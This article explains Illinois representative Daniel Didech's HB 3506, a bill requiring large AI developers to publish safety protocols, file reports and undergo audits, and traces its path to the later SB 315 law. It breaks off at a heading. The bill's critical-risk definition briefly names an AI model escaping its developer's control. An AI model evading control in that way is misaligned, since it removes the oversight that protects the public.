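# Daniel Didech and Illinois HB 3506 on frontier AI safety protocols

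## Who is Daniel Didech, and what has Didech said about AI risk?

Daniel Didech is a Democratic member of the Illinois House of Representatives from Buffalo Grove, a suburb northwest of Chicago. In February 2025 he filed HB 3506, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act, which would have made the largest AI developers publish and follow safety protocols, report regularly on severe risks and hire outside auditors. The bill cleared a House committee but never reached a floor vote.

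Didech is better known for SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, than for HB 3506. He was the House sponsor of SB 315 in 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 of that year. The two bills share a subject and a House sponsor, but their texts, thresholds and outcomes differ.

### Career and committee posts

Didech is an attorney with a history degree from Roosevelt University in Chicago and a law degree from Valparaiso University. While in law school, he worked at the Congressional Research Service, which prepares policy analysis for members of Congress, and in the workers' compensation bureau of the Illinois attorney general's office. He became supervisor of Vernon Township, in Lake County, in 2017. In 2018 he won the 59th district's seat in the Illinois House, which Carol Sente was giving up. He took office on January 9, 2019, according to Ballotpedia's *Daniel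 Didech*. He won re-election in 2020, 2022 and 2024, with about 64 percent of the vote in 2024. The district includes all or part of Buffalo Grove, Vernon Hills, Mundelein, Wheeling and several neighboring suburbs.

Most of Didech's legislative work has not involved AI. Since 2023 he has chaired the House Gaming Committee, which covers gambling, and he was chief House sponsor of a 2026 law that recognizes gambling disorder as an addiction. Some of his earlier bills dealt with fertility fraud and with "Do Not Flush" labels on products that clog sewers.

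Didech is vice-chair of the House Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, and IT Committee, which heard HB 3506 on March 20, 2025. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *House Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, & IT Committee Hearing Details* (2025), the members approved the bill by 7 votes to 4, while they approved two other bills 12 to 0 at the same hearing.

Didech's current term ends on January 13, 2027. He ran for another in the Democratic primary of March 17, 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Illinois House of Representatives District 59*. Democrats expanded their supermajorities in both chambers in the November 3 general election, CBS News reported in *Illinois Democrats sweep statewide races, expand already-historic supermajorities in House and Senate* (2026), but that chamber-wide result does not show who won the 59th District.

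### Foundation models and frontier models

HB 3506 dealt with developers of foundation models, which are AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A developer trains one model on a very large body of text, and it can then draft a contract, write software or answer a question about chemistry. This generality is useful, but it makes the risks hard to list in advance because the model wasn't built for one purpose whose dangers a regulator could study.

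JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) describes frontier models as the most advanced and most expensive AI models. SB 315 and the laws it follows need a definition lawyers can apply, so they define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a leading AI chip of 2023, would need nearly 3,200 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand such chips running together at full speed would need about 116 days, so only an organization with a very large computing budget can train a frontier model.

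Legislators have drawn the line there partly because the harms they have in mind, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, require a highly capable model, and capability has tended to rise with the amount of computation used in training. A developer can also count computing operations before the finished model is tested, whereas a legal test based on dangerous abilities would require measuring those abilities first. And a small company that adapts someone else's model for a dental practice would gain little from having to write a plan against mass casualties, but would still have to pay for one.

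SB 315 also filters by company size. It places its main duties on large frontier developers, meaning frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. Together, the two filters aim the law at the most capable models from the largest companies, as Schweikert (2026) explains in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. In *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, Schweikert (2026) names Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies of this kind. The first amendment to HB 3506 instead defined a "large developer" by what a company spends on training compute.

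All of these tests are proxies. A company with little revenue but generous investors could train a very capable model and still not count as a large frontier developer. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation, so the compute threshold becomes less accurate over time unless someone revises it. However, companies and state officials can tell fairly easily whether a model exceeds it.

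### How a bill moves through the Illinois House

HB 3506 got less than halfway from filing to law. A House member files a bill with the clerk, who reads its title to the chamber without debate, which is called the first reading. The Rules Committee, a small panel that the majority's leadership controls, then decides whether to assign the bill to a committee that deals with its subject. HB 3506 was in the Rules Committee from February 18 to March 11, 2025, according to the dates in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 3506* (2025).

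The subject committee hears witnesses, considers amendments and votes on whether to recommend that the full House pass the bill. Members of the public and lobbyists can register support or opposition by filing witness slips. If the committee votes in favor, the bill goes on the House calendar for second reading, when the House considers floor amendments. The sponsor can hold the bill at that stage while negotiating changes, which must also go through the Rules Committee before the House can adopt them.

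Third reading is the final debate and recorded vote. A bill needs 60 votes to pass, a majority of the House's 118 members, regardless of how many are present. This is the "floor vote" that HB 3506 never got.

House rules set a deadline for each stage. A bill that misses one normally leaves the floor calendar and returns to the Rules Committee without having been voted down. This step is called re-referral, and bills often go no further. Formally, the bill remains pending, and the leadership can bring it back until the two-year General Assembly closes.

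A bill that passes the House goes through three more readings and another committee in the Senate. If the Senate amends it, the House must agree to the changes. The legislature then has 30 days to send the bill to the governor, who has 60 days to sign or veto it. If the governor does neither, it becomes law. SB 315 began in the Senate, which passed it 52 to 5. The House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, 2026, and Pritzker signed it 40 days later.

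### Didech's statements on AI

Didech's quoted remarks on AI date from 2026, mainly from the days when the House voted on SB 315 and when the bill was signed, and they concern that bill. Using them to explain why he filed HB 3506 fifteen months earlier requires an inference, but a fairly safe one, because both bills rest on the premise that a few developers should have to plan publicly for severe harms.

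The legislative findings in Didech's amendment to HB 3506 are weak evidence of how he himself thinks or talks about AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), which Didech filed on March 18, 2025, opens with a finding that AI could "catalyze innovation" and bring a wide range of benefits to Illinois residents. Findings are declared on behalf of the whole legislature. This one also follows, almost word for word, a finding in SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, which suggests that the drafters used that bill as a model.

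Didech begins his remarks on AI with its benefits. On the House floor on May 27, 2026, he called AI "among the most significant technological developments of modern time" and said that it could greatly improve people's lives throughout the world, but "only if deployed and developed responsibly." Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) quotes his next sentence, in which he called SB 315 an important bill for moving "towards that world." Shortly before those remarks, and minutes before the vote, he had told NBC News that AI was, in his opinion, among the most significant innovations "in the history of humanity," and had predicted better health, a higher quality of life and greater productivity.

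Didech attributes both the benefits and the risks of AI to the power of the tools. He said in that interview that they are so powerful that "there's also some potential risk," and that the bill would put guardrails around some of the worst of it. This is milder language than some advocates of AI regulation use. He was firmer in his floor speech, where he referred to "the most catastrophic risks that advanced AI systems pose to public safety," but there too he was speaking only about the most extreme risks. Didech does not predict a catastrophe or estimate the probability of one in any of these remarks.

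At the signing ceremony in Chicago on July 6, Didech argued that the harms the law addresses are not theoretical, in remarks that Dougherty (2026) quotes in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. "We have already seen the first AI-inspired mass shooting," Didech said. He added that attackers had already used AI systems against a municipal water and drainage utility. He also alluded to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had described as too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public.

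These examples support different conclusions. SB 315 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Didech gave no casualty figures or damage estimates for the shooting or the attack on the utility. As he described them, they show that AI has already played a part in violence and sabotage, which is a good answer to someone who thinks AI harms are imaginary but a weaker one to someone who accepts the small harms and doubts the very large ones. Mythos fits the law more closely because its developer judged, before any public release, that the model's abilities were too dangerous to hand out. But the company held back without a statute in force, so a skeptic could cite Mythos as evidence that a law is unnecessary. Didech's case for legislation has to be that the public should not depend on every company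 making that choice.

In the same speech, Didech gave his fullest statement on the role of government. He compared AI with automobiles, electricity and air travel, which had all brought enormous benefits and real risks. He said government had responded in every case "not by banning the technology and not by taking a hands-off approach," but with safeguards that let ordinary people trust it.

The comparison is sound within limits, but it makes the past look a little better than it was. Cars had been on American roads for more than half a century before Congress created federal safety standards for them in 1966. Aviation rules came faster, with federal law requiring aircraft certification and pilot licensing from 1926, a little over twenty years after the first powered flight. Insurers and engineers did much of the early work on electrical safety, writing a national wiring code in 1897 that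 cities and states later adopted. The safeguards often came late and after many deaths, which an advocate of early legislation could take as a reason to hurry. The analogy is weaker when it comes to the type of safeguard. Cars must meet government crash standards, while SB 315 has each developer write and publish its own plan for managing catastrophic risk and submit to outside audits. This makes the law more like early electrical safety than modern aviation regulation.

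Didech's rejection of both a ban and a hands-off approach is compatible with a wide range of policies, from a voluntary code backed by government to a licensing agency with power to block a release. His position does differ from that of people who want to halt frontier development. It also differs from that of the White House, which NBC News reported has strongly opposed provisions like those in SB 315, arguing that they could hamstring the industry and leave companies with a jumble of state rules. The breadth of his position helps explain how he could support two bills with different thresholds and duties without changing it.

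Like many critics of state AI laws, Didech would prefer federal regulation. "The states shouldn't be doing this," he told NBC News, adding that a federal approach would be the best way to regulate catastrophic risks. He justified SB 315 as a second-best option because Congress had not taken up the issue and the technology was developing fast, so "states have had no choice but to step in." At the signing, Pritzker was harsher about Washington, saying that many in Congress were captive to special interests that profit from an unregulated industry, whereas Didech had cited only inaction in May. Didech could want a national law that sets a minimum and lets Illinois demand more, or one that replaces state laws altogether. NBC News quoted nothing from him on that choice, which matters for predicting how long a state law like SB 315 will last.

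Didech's concerns extend beyond catastrophic risk. At the signing, he said the state would probably need to look further at AI's risks to public safety in medical care and education. Health had been the first benefit of AI he mentioned in May. In both fields, the questions are mostly about how hospitals and schools use models, so they call for different rules from those aimed at the few companies that train the largest models. Illinois legislators had already started on some of those questions that spring. One bill, which passed the Senate without opposition, would have stopped teachers from using AI to assign grades.

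## What would HB 3506 have required?

Most of HB 3506's provisions would have helped outsiders check whether a large AI developer was following its own published safety protocol.

The bill has three versions. The first is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). A House committee replaced that text entirely with Committee Amendment 1 before approving the bill on March 20, 2025. On April 8, Didech filed Floor Amendment 2, which would have replaced the full text again, but the Illinois General Assembly's record of the bill shows no vote on it. Amendment 1 is therefore the version that stalled, and Amendment 2 shows what Didech was willing to change.

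### Which companies the bill covered

The introduced bill would have applied to any company that had trained at least one foundation model with computing power worth $100 million or more at cloud prices. Companies that owned their data centers would have had to use the same prices, even if their own computing cost less. The bill set no time limit, so a company that had trained one such model would have remained covered permanently.

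Amendment 1 introduced the term "large developer" for a company that had developed a foundation model with at least $5 million of computing power and, in the preceding 12 months, had used at least $100 million of computing power on foundation models.

The introduced bill would not apply to a company that trained a $60 million model in January and a $50 million model in September, because neither model reaches $100 million. Under Amendment 1, the same company would be a large developer, because both models pass the $5 million mark and the year's total is $110 million. Amendment 1 also excluded some companies that the introduced bill covered, such as one that trained a single $100 million model three years ago and only small models since. A company that spent $100 million on one model this year and then stopped training models would also be excluded once 12 months had passed.

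Ball and Ramakrishnan make the best case for this kind of change in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published a few months later. They argue that the law should select which companies to regulate by their total spending, because the computing power behind any one model is becoming a poor guide to its abilities. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that could beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. A company's budget also changes more slowly than its technology and is easier for legislators to follow.

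Amendment 1 went only part of the way. It still counted computing power used to develop models and ignored other research spending, so it kept some of the measurement problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. No version of HB 3506 specified whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, or whether the total includes computing power used to generate artificial training data. The bill also had no rule for combining the spending of affiliated companies, although courts have ways to deal with a business that splits itself up to avoid a law.

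### Critical risk

HB 3506 defined a critical risk as a foreseeable risk that a developer's work on a foundation model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk could arise while a company was developing or storing a model, so a model that might be stolen could pose a critical risk before its release.

The introduced bill listed four routes to such harm:

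- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack;
- conduct with limited human intervention that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Amendment 1 removed loss of control from the list and put it among the possibilities that a company's tests must take into account. This makes some sense, because a model that escapes control hurts people only by doing something further, such as attacking a power grid, and the remaining routes cover most of what it might do. But the amended definition would leave out a case where an escaped model caused $1 billion in damage through an accident that would not be a crime for a human.

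The amendment also replaced "non-trivial" risk with "material" risk. Neither version specified a probability. "Non-trivial" excludes only negligible risks. Lawyers generally call something "material" if it is important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision, so the change would have given companies more room to argue that a remote danger didn't count. The difference may have been small in practice, because even a low probability of killing hundreds of people matters to most decisions.

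In all three versions, harm by a human attacker counted only if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely." A chatbot that repeated a passage from a widely available chemistry textbook would probably not have met that standard, but one that corrected an attacker's failed experiment might have.

### The safety and security protocol

The bill centered on the protocol. The introduced text listed 13 things the protocol had to describe in detail. Amendment 1 listed 12 because it moved the general subject of managing critical risks into the opening of the definition.

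Most importantly, a company would have had to state the threshold at which it would consider a critical risk intolerable, justify that threshold, and explain what it would do if a model crossed it. It would also have had to describe how it would test for critical risks, decide whether to release a dangerous model, protect its models from theft, limit the remaining risks, and respond to an emergency. Finally, it would have had to say whether it would test a model again after modifying it, giving more people access to it, or combining it with other software.

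Those tests had to account for people misusing or altering the model. Amendment 1 required them to also account for someone running it with more computing power. Many recent models give better answers when they have more computing time on a question, so a test with little computing time can understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

A company could have answered "none" to several items. HB 3506 would have required it to name the outside experts, "if any," who received unredacted versions of the protocol, and to describe any role for financially disinterested third parties, but would not have required it to give either group a role.

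The company would then have had to "produce, implement, follow, and conspicuously publish" the protocol. The word "follow" had the most legal force because it would have turned a company's description of its own practices into a duty the state could enforce. The company could still have changed the protocol, and would have had 30 days after a material change took effect to publish it. It could have relaxed a rule, released a model under the relaxed rule the next day, and told the public four weeks later. The main restraint was that the protocol had to state the conditions for changing it, but the company would have chosen those conditions as well.

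### Reports on risks and releases

HB 3506 would have required developers to publish a report every 90 days, called a risk assessment report in the introduced bill and a transparency report in Amendment 1. Each report would have given the conclusions of any risk assessments from the reporting period. For each type of critical risk, it would also have included an assessment of the developer's most dangerous model, "whether deployed or not," if that assessment had changed since the last report. This would have given the public some information about powerful models that companies had built but not released.

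The report would have had to explain a new deployment only if the model, without safeguards, would pose a higher critical risk than anything the company had already deployed. In that case, the company would have had to give its reasons for going ahead, how it made the decision and the safeguards it had put in place. Most smaller or cheaper releases would not have needed this explanation. But the bill's definition of deployment included a company's own use of a model, except as reasonably necessary to develop that model or to evaluate models. A company that used a new model to run part of its business could have had to report it before any customer saw it.

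Each report would have covered the period from 120 to 30 days before its submission, so the explanation would have appeared 30 to 120 days after a model's deployment. For example, a report submitted on April 1 would have covered December 2 to March 2. If the company deployed a model on March 1, the explanation would have appeared in that report, 31 days later. If it deployed the model on March 3, the explanation would have appeared in the next report, on June 30, 119 days later.

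Floor Amendment 2, in the Illinois General Assembly's text, would have required a report only every 180 days and moved the reporting period to between 240 and 60 days before submission. For deployments spread evenly through the year, the average delay between deployment and report would have doubled from 75 days to 150. Companies would have written half as many reports and had more time to prepare them. But the delay could have reached eight months, and a company can replace its best model in that time, so some explanations would have been about models that were no longer the company's most capable.

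Ball and Ramakrishnan favor reports at regular intervals because a rule tied to each "new model" forces someone to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. HB 3506 mostly avoided this problem by also covering modified versions. The two would also have companies promptly disclose major risky decisions made between reports, which HB 3506 did not require.

### Records, redactions and audits

HB 3506 would have required a developer to keep records of its critical-risk tests and their results for at least five years, in enough detail for qualified outsiders to repeat the tests. It would also have prohibited knowingly false or materially misleading statements and omissions in or about the developer's protocol and reports. A company that honestly misjudged a model's abilities would not have broken this rule.

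The bill let companies redact published documents where reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It required them to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allowed, keep the full version for at least five years, and let the attorney general inspect it on request. Amendment 1 extended the protection to the auditor's trade secrets, and Amendment 2 added customer and employee privacy. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill, partly over trade secrets.

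HB 3506 would have required the developer to hire a "reputable third-party auditor" at least once a year. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its protocol, noted any passages too unclear to check, and reported possible violations of the rules on false statements and redactions. The developer would have had to provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Amendment 1 required the auditor to use at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models. No version defined "reputable" or barred an auditor from having other business with the developer.

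The introduced bill and Amendment 1 gave the company 90 days to publish the finished audit report. Amendment 2 instead required the company to keep the report for five years and show it to the attorney general on request. Journalists, researchers and competitors would have lost access to the report, and the attorney general would have learned of a problem in it only by asking for it. A leftover clause still let the auditor redact information that the company had to publish under the audit section, although that section no longer required any publication.

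### Protections for whistleblowers

The introduced bill relied mostly on the existing Illinois Whistleblower Act. It would have protected employees who told the attorney general about an "unreasonable or substantial" critical risk, and it would have required an internal channel for anonymous warnings. The company would have had to send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and, at least once a quarter, share the disclosures with directors and officers who had no conflict of interest.

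Amendment 1 kept the internal channel and added much more detailed protections for workers at large developers with at least one employee in Illinois. These developers could not retaliate against an employee who, in good faith, reported a critical risk to a government agency, a supervisor or a board member. Threatening to report a worker's immigration status counted as retaliation. The attorney general could issue subpoenas and seek up to $10,000 for each repeat violation within five years. Employees could sue for reinstatement, back pay with interest, legal costs, up to $10,000 in damages and a separate $10,000 penalty payable to them.

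Contractors often test AI models for dangerous abilities. Amendment 1 expressly counted as employees any contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors who worked on critical risk. Amendment 2 dropped that wording, which left their protection against retaliation less certain. Amendment 2 instead prohibited contracts that would stop them from telling a government agency about a critical risk.

### Enforcement and reasonable care

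The attorney general could have sued a company that violated the sections on protocols, reports and audits, and a court could have imposed a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The bill did not make clear whether that limit applied to each violation or to the whole case. For a company spending $100 million a year on computing power, $1 million is one percent of that amount. The court would have had to consider how serious the violation was and whether it could have led to a critical risk materializing.

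The attorney general could also have sought a court order, which could have mattered more than the fine. The bill allowed this for any violation, and also when a developer's activities presented "an imminent threat of catastrophic harm to the public." As worded, the second ground did not require a violation, so it was the closest HB 3506 came to letting the attorney general stop a dangerous release. The attorney general would still have had to discover the danger in time and persuade a judge that it was imminent.

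HB 3506 also contained guidance for negligence cases, in which a court decides whether someone failed to take reasonable care. That duty already exists in the common law, the body of law that judges develop through their decisions. The bill listed four factors as "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's protocol and how closely the developer followed it;
- how its handling of critical risks compared with that of similar developers;
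- how responsibly it informed the public about those risks;
- whether the social benefit of what it did outweighed the risk.

A company's protocol could therefore have helped or hurt it in court, depending on how good the protocol was and whether the company followed it. Matching the rest of the industry would not have been a complete defense because, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains, courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which may differ from what is common. The social benefit factor could have helped developers. They could have cited one of the bill's opening findings, which named lower prices, easier access for safety researchers and better privacy as important benefits.

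Unlike HB 3506, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, a separate bill from 2026, limited developers' liability. A developer that published a protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly.

### What the bill left out

Under HB 3506, a company could have trained and released a model without a license or state approval. The bill would not have set a maximum level of risk. Its thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion would have defined which dangers a company had to plan for, but the company would have decided how much of that danger to tolerate.

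HB 3506 would not have set a fixed duty to report incidents to the state either. The protocol had to state under what conditions the company would report an incident, and to whom. A company could have set those conditions so narrowly that it hardly ever had to report. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible rules, from simple disclosure to the licenses and constant inspections that govern nuclear power plants. HB 3506 belongs in the middle, since it would have required a plan, compliance with the plan and an outside audit.

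### Should developers write their own rules?

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, defend this general approach, which they call management-based regulation. Under it, the state requires a company to identify its risks, plan for them and check its own work, but leaves much of the method to the company. A developer knows more about its models than a regulator does, and AI systems differ so much and change so quickly that one detailed rule would fit many of them badly.

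The approach has worked elsewhere. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found lower toxic air pollution in states with pollution-prevention planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after food-safety planning requirements. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from fields where failures are fairly frequent. If a juice factory has a bad safety plan, people get sick and investigators can trace the cause, whereas a bad plan for preventing an engineered pandemic could look fine for years because nobody had tested it.

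The thresholds in HB 3506 also had a political advantage. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes Holden Karnofsky's "if-then commitments," in which a company promises certain protections if a model gains a certain ability. People can support such a promise without agreeing on whether the dangerous ability is close. The bill's thresholds followed the same pattern, so a legislator who doubted that AI would soon help build a weapon could still have voted for the bill.

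The obvious objection is that a company may write rules too weak to restrain it. The best evidence for this is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

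Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which can differ from what they do, and used a demanding standard for a young industry. The companies had also written their frameworks without HB 3506's list of required contents. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so better protocols were possible without inventing anything new. The study still makes it hard to assume that companies would choose strong rules on their own.

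HB 3506 partly guarded against vague or weak protocols. A protocol had to describe its thresholds and procedures "in detail," so the attorney general could have argued that a page of vague assurances wasn't a protocol. The auditor had to point out unclear passages, a requirement aimed at phrases like "as appropriate." But an auditor could not fail a company for setting a clear threshold at a reckless level. The penalties would also have given a cautious company some reason to promise less, since a loose protocol would have been easier to follow and given the state fewer promises to enforce. The negligence factors would have given companies a reason to promise more, though mainly those that expected to be in court after a disaster.

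The bill's main protection against weak rules was publication, which would have let outside experts compare companies' protocols. Amendment 2 kept the protocols public but removed the published audits, which would have shown where a company's practice fell short of its promises. Coglianese and Crum warn that companies can treat planning as a formality unless someone keeps checking, and they suggest that a regulator might approve the plans for riskier systems. If Illinois had added that power to HB 3506, it would have needed officials who could tell a good plan from a bad one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that very few people in government have that expertise.

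## Why did HB 3506 stall, and how did a later bill become law?

HB 3506 stalled because the House did not vote on it before a deadline on April 11, 2025. The official record contains no explanation. Thirteen months later, SB 315 passed the Senate and then the House within a week, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic and legislative leaders of both parties.

### HB 3506 in 2025

Didech filed HB 3506 on February 7, 2025, and the House cybersecurity committee approved it 7 to 4 along party lines on March 20. The Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2025) lists yes votes from seven Democrats, including Didech, and no votes from Republicans David Friess, Norine Hammond, Paul Jacobs and Jeff Keicher. One Democrat, Jaime Andrade, did not vote.

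The bill was still changing when the committee approved it. Miller (2025) reports in *AI safety bill advances to Illinois House floor* that members approved it after Didech agreed to keep working on amendments, and despite opposition from the tech industry and other business groups. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce, one of the opponents, called the bill "inherently problematic from a compliance perspective" in its report on the 2025 session and predicted many trade secret concerns, but did not say which duties companies would struggle to meet. HB 3506 let companies redact trade secrets, so the Chamber must have either doubted that the redaction rules would work or objected to showing the material to an auditor at all.

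The bill reached second reading on March 26, and the House held it there. Didech filed Floor Amendment 2 on April 8, and the Rules Committee sent it to the cybersecurity committee the same day. Three days later the deadline passed, and both the bill and the amendment went back to the Rules Committee. The Illinois General Assembly recorded no further action on the bill until January 21, 2026, when Representative Matt Hanson, a Democrat, became its only co-sponsor.

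HB 3506 remains formally pending until the current General Assembly ends in January 2027. It will then lapse, and reviving the idea will require a new bill. The leadership has little reason to take up HB 3506 before then, since SB 315 now covers most of the same subjects.

### Possible reasons for the stall

The most likely immediate cause is the unfinished amendment. Didech had promised changes in March but filed them only three days before the deadline. That left three days for the committee to hear the amendment and for the House to adopt it and hold a final vote on the bill. Amendment 2 looks like an attempt to win over businesses, because it halved the number of reports and kept the audits from the public. The record doesn't show whether any opponent accepted these changes.

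Neither Republican opposition nor business opposition can explain the stall by itself. Democrats held 78 House seats, 18 more than they needed to pass a bill. In the same session, the House voted 79 to 35 for HB 35, which would have limited health insurers' use of AI to deny claims, although the Illinois Chamber of Commerce opposed that bill too.

HB 35 then died in the Senate without a committee vote. So did HB 3646, which would have extended the state's AI task force and had passed the House 111 to 0 with the Chamber's support. AI bills did poorly in Illinois that year, even uncontroversial ones. Didech may have found too few Democrats willing to vote for HB 3506, or the leadership may have had other priorities, but both explanations are guesses.

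Timing probably mattered as well. In April 2025 no state had a frontier safety law, so Illinois would have been the first, and Newsom had vetoed California's SB 1047 only seven months earlier. By the spring of 2026, California and New York both had such laws, and the largest developers had to comply with them whatever Illinois did.

### Four approaches in 2026

Didech tried again in 2026 with HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would have required large frontier developers to plan for catastrophic risks, and "large chatbot providers" to plan for the risk that a chatbot would injure a child or cause severe emotional distress. A chatbot provider counted as large if it had at least $25 million in annual revenue and a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users.

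HB 4705 kept the audits and whistleblower protections of HB 3506 but would have prohibited a large frontier developer from using or deploying a frontier model if that would pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk." HB 3506 had let the company decide how much risk to tolerate. HB 4705 would also have required developers to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days, and allowed the attorney general to update the bill's main definitions as the technology changed.

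Child protection could have won votes for the rest of the bill, because many legislators have heard from parents about chatbots and few have heard from constituents about engineered pathogens. The drawback of combining the two subjects was that the $25 million threshold would have covered companies far smaller than the frontier developers, giving each a reason to lobby against the bill.

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic supported SB 3261, a Senate bill that used the same kind of public safety and child protection plan. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, had filed on February 4. That bill would have shielded developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, provided the developers had not acted intentionally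 or recklessly. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), a developer could have met the bill's publication duties by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by entering into certain agreements with a federal agency.

Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card." Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent and recklessness are unusual standards for companies doing highly dangerous things, because fault typically doesn't matter in such cases. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected to giving companies near total protection in return for publishing a plan. OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology.

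In Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that advocates AI regulation, cited a poll in which 90 percent of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because an opponent of SB 3444 commissioned the question and the bill offered only a conditional exemption for extreme events. Legislators would still have found the result hard to ignore.

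Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat from Lake County, had filed SB 3312 a day before Cunningham's bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the bill, which is close to California's SB 53. It calls for a published frontier AI framework, incident reports to the state emergency management agency, and a consortium to develop a public computing resource called ILCompute. SB 3312 and SB 3444 both went to the Senate's committee on AI and social media, which advanced neither. On May 22, 2026, the day after the Senate passed SB 315, both bills returned to the Assignments Committee, the Senate's counterpart to the House Rules Committee.

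### How SB 315 passed

SB 315 began as a placeholder that Senate President Don Harmon filed in January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech," as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows. Illinois leaders file many such bills with trivial contents so that members can insert a real proposal after the deadlines for new bills have passed. SB 315 missed the same April 11 deadline as HB 3506. The Senate revived it on May 7, 2026, and four days later Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments that turned it into an AI bill.

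SB 315 became part of an eight-bill package on AI. Cunningham said the sponsors had modeled the package on California and New York legislation to create a "de facto national standard," according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate AI*. The Senate passed SB 315 on May 21 by 52 votes to 5. All five no votes came from Republicans.

House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch took up the bill when it arrived and handed it to Didech the same day. On May 25 the House voted 66 to 29 to waive its notice rule for committee hearings. Such motions often cover a batch of bills, so the 29 votes are weak evidence of opposition to SB 315. The House Executive Committee approved the bill 12 to 0 the next day, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27.

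Didech then filed a motion to reconsider the vote he had just won and withdrew it two days later. Such a motion keeps a bill from leaving the chamber until the House deals with the motion. LegiScan records no reason for the delay.

SB 315's sponsors show how much had changed since HB 3506. Welch and House Republican leader Tony McCombie signed on as chief co-sponsors, as did Senate Republican leader John Curran and Cunningham, whose own bill had just failed. Hammond and Keicher, who had voted against HB 3506 in committee, co-sponsored SB 315. Their change of position is good evidence that SB 315 was easier for Republicans to support, but it doesn't establish whether the text, the companies' backing or a year of advances in AI persuaded them.

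### What SB 315 took from the earlier bills

SB 3312 is the clearest predecessor of SB 315. The two bills share a title, a Senate sponsor and a "frontier AI framework," and both direct incident reports to the same state agency. LegiScan's summary of SB 315 does not mention ILCompute.

The link to Didech's bills is weaker. SB 315 requires annual audits and protects whistleblowers, as HB 3506 and HB 4705 would have done, while the synopsis of SB 3312 lists neither. Didech's bills may have shaped those provisions. But SB 1047 had also required annual audits, so the drafters could have taken that idea from elsewhere. Schweikert reported that the May amendments drew on requests from the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

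SB 3444's liability shield did not become law. Developers got a much smaller concession in a late amendment clarifying that SB 315 does not itself give private individuals a right to sue. SB 3444 was closer than SB 315 to HB 3506 in vocabulary, since it used both "safety and security protocol" and "transparency report." This overlap is weak evidence that SB 3444 drew on HB 3506, because SB 1047 had already used the first term.

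### Why the largest developers supported it

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315, although large developers had long said they would prefer one federal law. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was well positioned to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could together create a "de facto national direction of travel," Dougherty reported. Legislators estimated that the three states had about 20 percent of the country's population and 40 percent of its AI market.

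Anthropic said the bill took practices that leading labs already followed voluntarily and made them a baseline for every leading developer, according to Governing. A company that already follows them has little to lose from such a law, and its less careful competitors must catch up. OpenAI's support is more surprising because it had been backing SB 3444 only a month earlier, and SB 315 offered no comparable protection from lawsuits. However, SB 315's rules were close to those OpenAI already faced in two other states.

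### The dispute over auditors

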